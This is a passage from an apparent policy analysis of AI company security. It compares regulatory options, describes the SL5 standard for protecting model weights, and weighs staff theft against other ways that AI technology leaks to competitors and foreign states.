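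- Congress could require developers of high-risk models to meet government standards, with inspections and penalties. This would give the strongest protection and impose the highest costs.
- The government could buy AI only from developers it had authorised. A company could avoid the rules by giving up federal business.
- The industry could certify its own members. Companies would probably find these standards easier to live with, but might set them too low.
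- Companies could continue to regulate themselves while the government shared intelligence, tested their defences and helped with vetting. This would cost companies least and leave the largest differences between them.

The White House's June 2026 memorandum on partnerships with willing companies is closest to the last option. That approach makes sense if the main obstacle is a lack of information about foreign spies, but it is less likely to work if companies know what to do and find it too expensive.

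The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project, is working out what the highest security level would require. It reports in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that more than 50 people take part, including decision-makers at AI companies, national-security leaders and data-centre operators. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), contains 43 controls and aims for protection against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. The standard begins with buildings, hardware and staffing, which take years to prepare.

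The standard also makes companies choose what they are protecting. *ICD 705 Facility Requirements*, its section on buildings, explains that the rules depend on whether a company is worried mainly about the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also about sabotage and the theft of algorithms. Official guidance is less advanced. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), from the US standards agency, was still a draft in July and offered only basic recommendations.

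### Staff theft and the other routes

AI technology can reach a competitor or a foreign state through theft by employees and in four other important ways. Policies on employees affect those four very differently.

Hackers can take weights, code, designs and written ideas. In 2023, a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. A hacker who takes over an employee's account can reach only what that employee could, so limiting everyone's access reduces the damage from hackers as well as from thieves on the staff. Screening by nationality does much less against hackers.

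Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, requires only customer accounts. xAI's policy describes it as a highly effective way to reproduce advanced abilities quickly with far less computing power. The remedy is to watch for customers who ask suspiciously many questions. Vetting staff does almost nothing to prevent distillation.

Open publication gives away ideas and sometimes complete models. Companies can decide what to publish, but researchers may reveal more than they intend when they discuss their work at a conference. Training researchers can reduce this risk, whatever their nationality.

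Finally, a competitor can hire the researcher for her general skill, which nobody can reliably separate from everything she learned in her last job.

Nobody knows how much technology is lost by each route. The speed at which Chinese models have caught up doesn't show this, because their developers may have relied on their own research, published work, experienced recruits, distillation or theft, in unknown proportions. An employee policy can reduce total losses only by the share that staff theft causes, multiplied by the share of those thefts the policy prevents. If staff theft causes 20 per cent of losses and the policy prevents half of it, total losses fall by 10 per cent. If the policy covers only foreign nationals, and they commit two-fifths of the thefts, preventing half of theirs reduces total losses by 4 per cent. The reduction would be smaller if anyone the policy stopped found another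 route.

These figures are invented, and an average of this kind suits ideas better than weights. Ideas leave a company continually and in many ways, so closing one route may make little difference. The weights of an unreleased model can all be stolen at once, and neither open publication nor lawful hiring would transfer them. Employee policy can therefore help most in protecting weights. If only 30 people can copy them, a company can vet and monitor all 30 closely, including US citizens. It cannot watch several thousand researchers that closely without driving some of them away.
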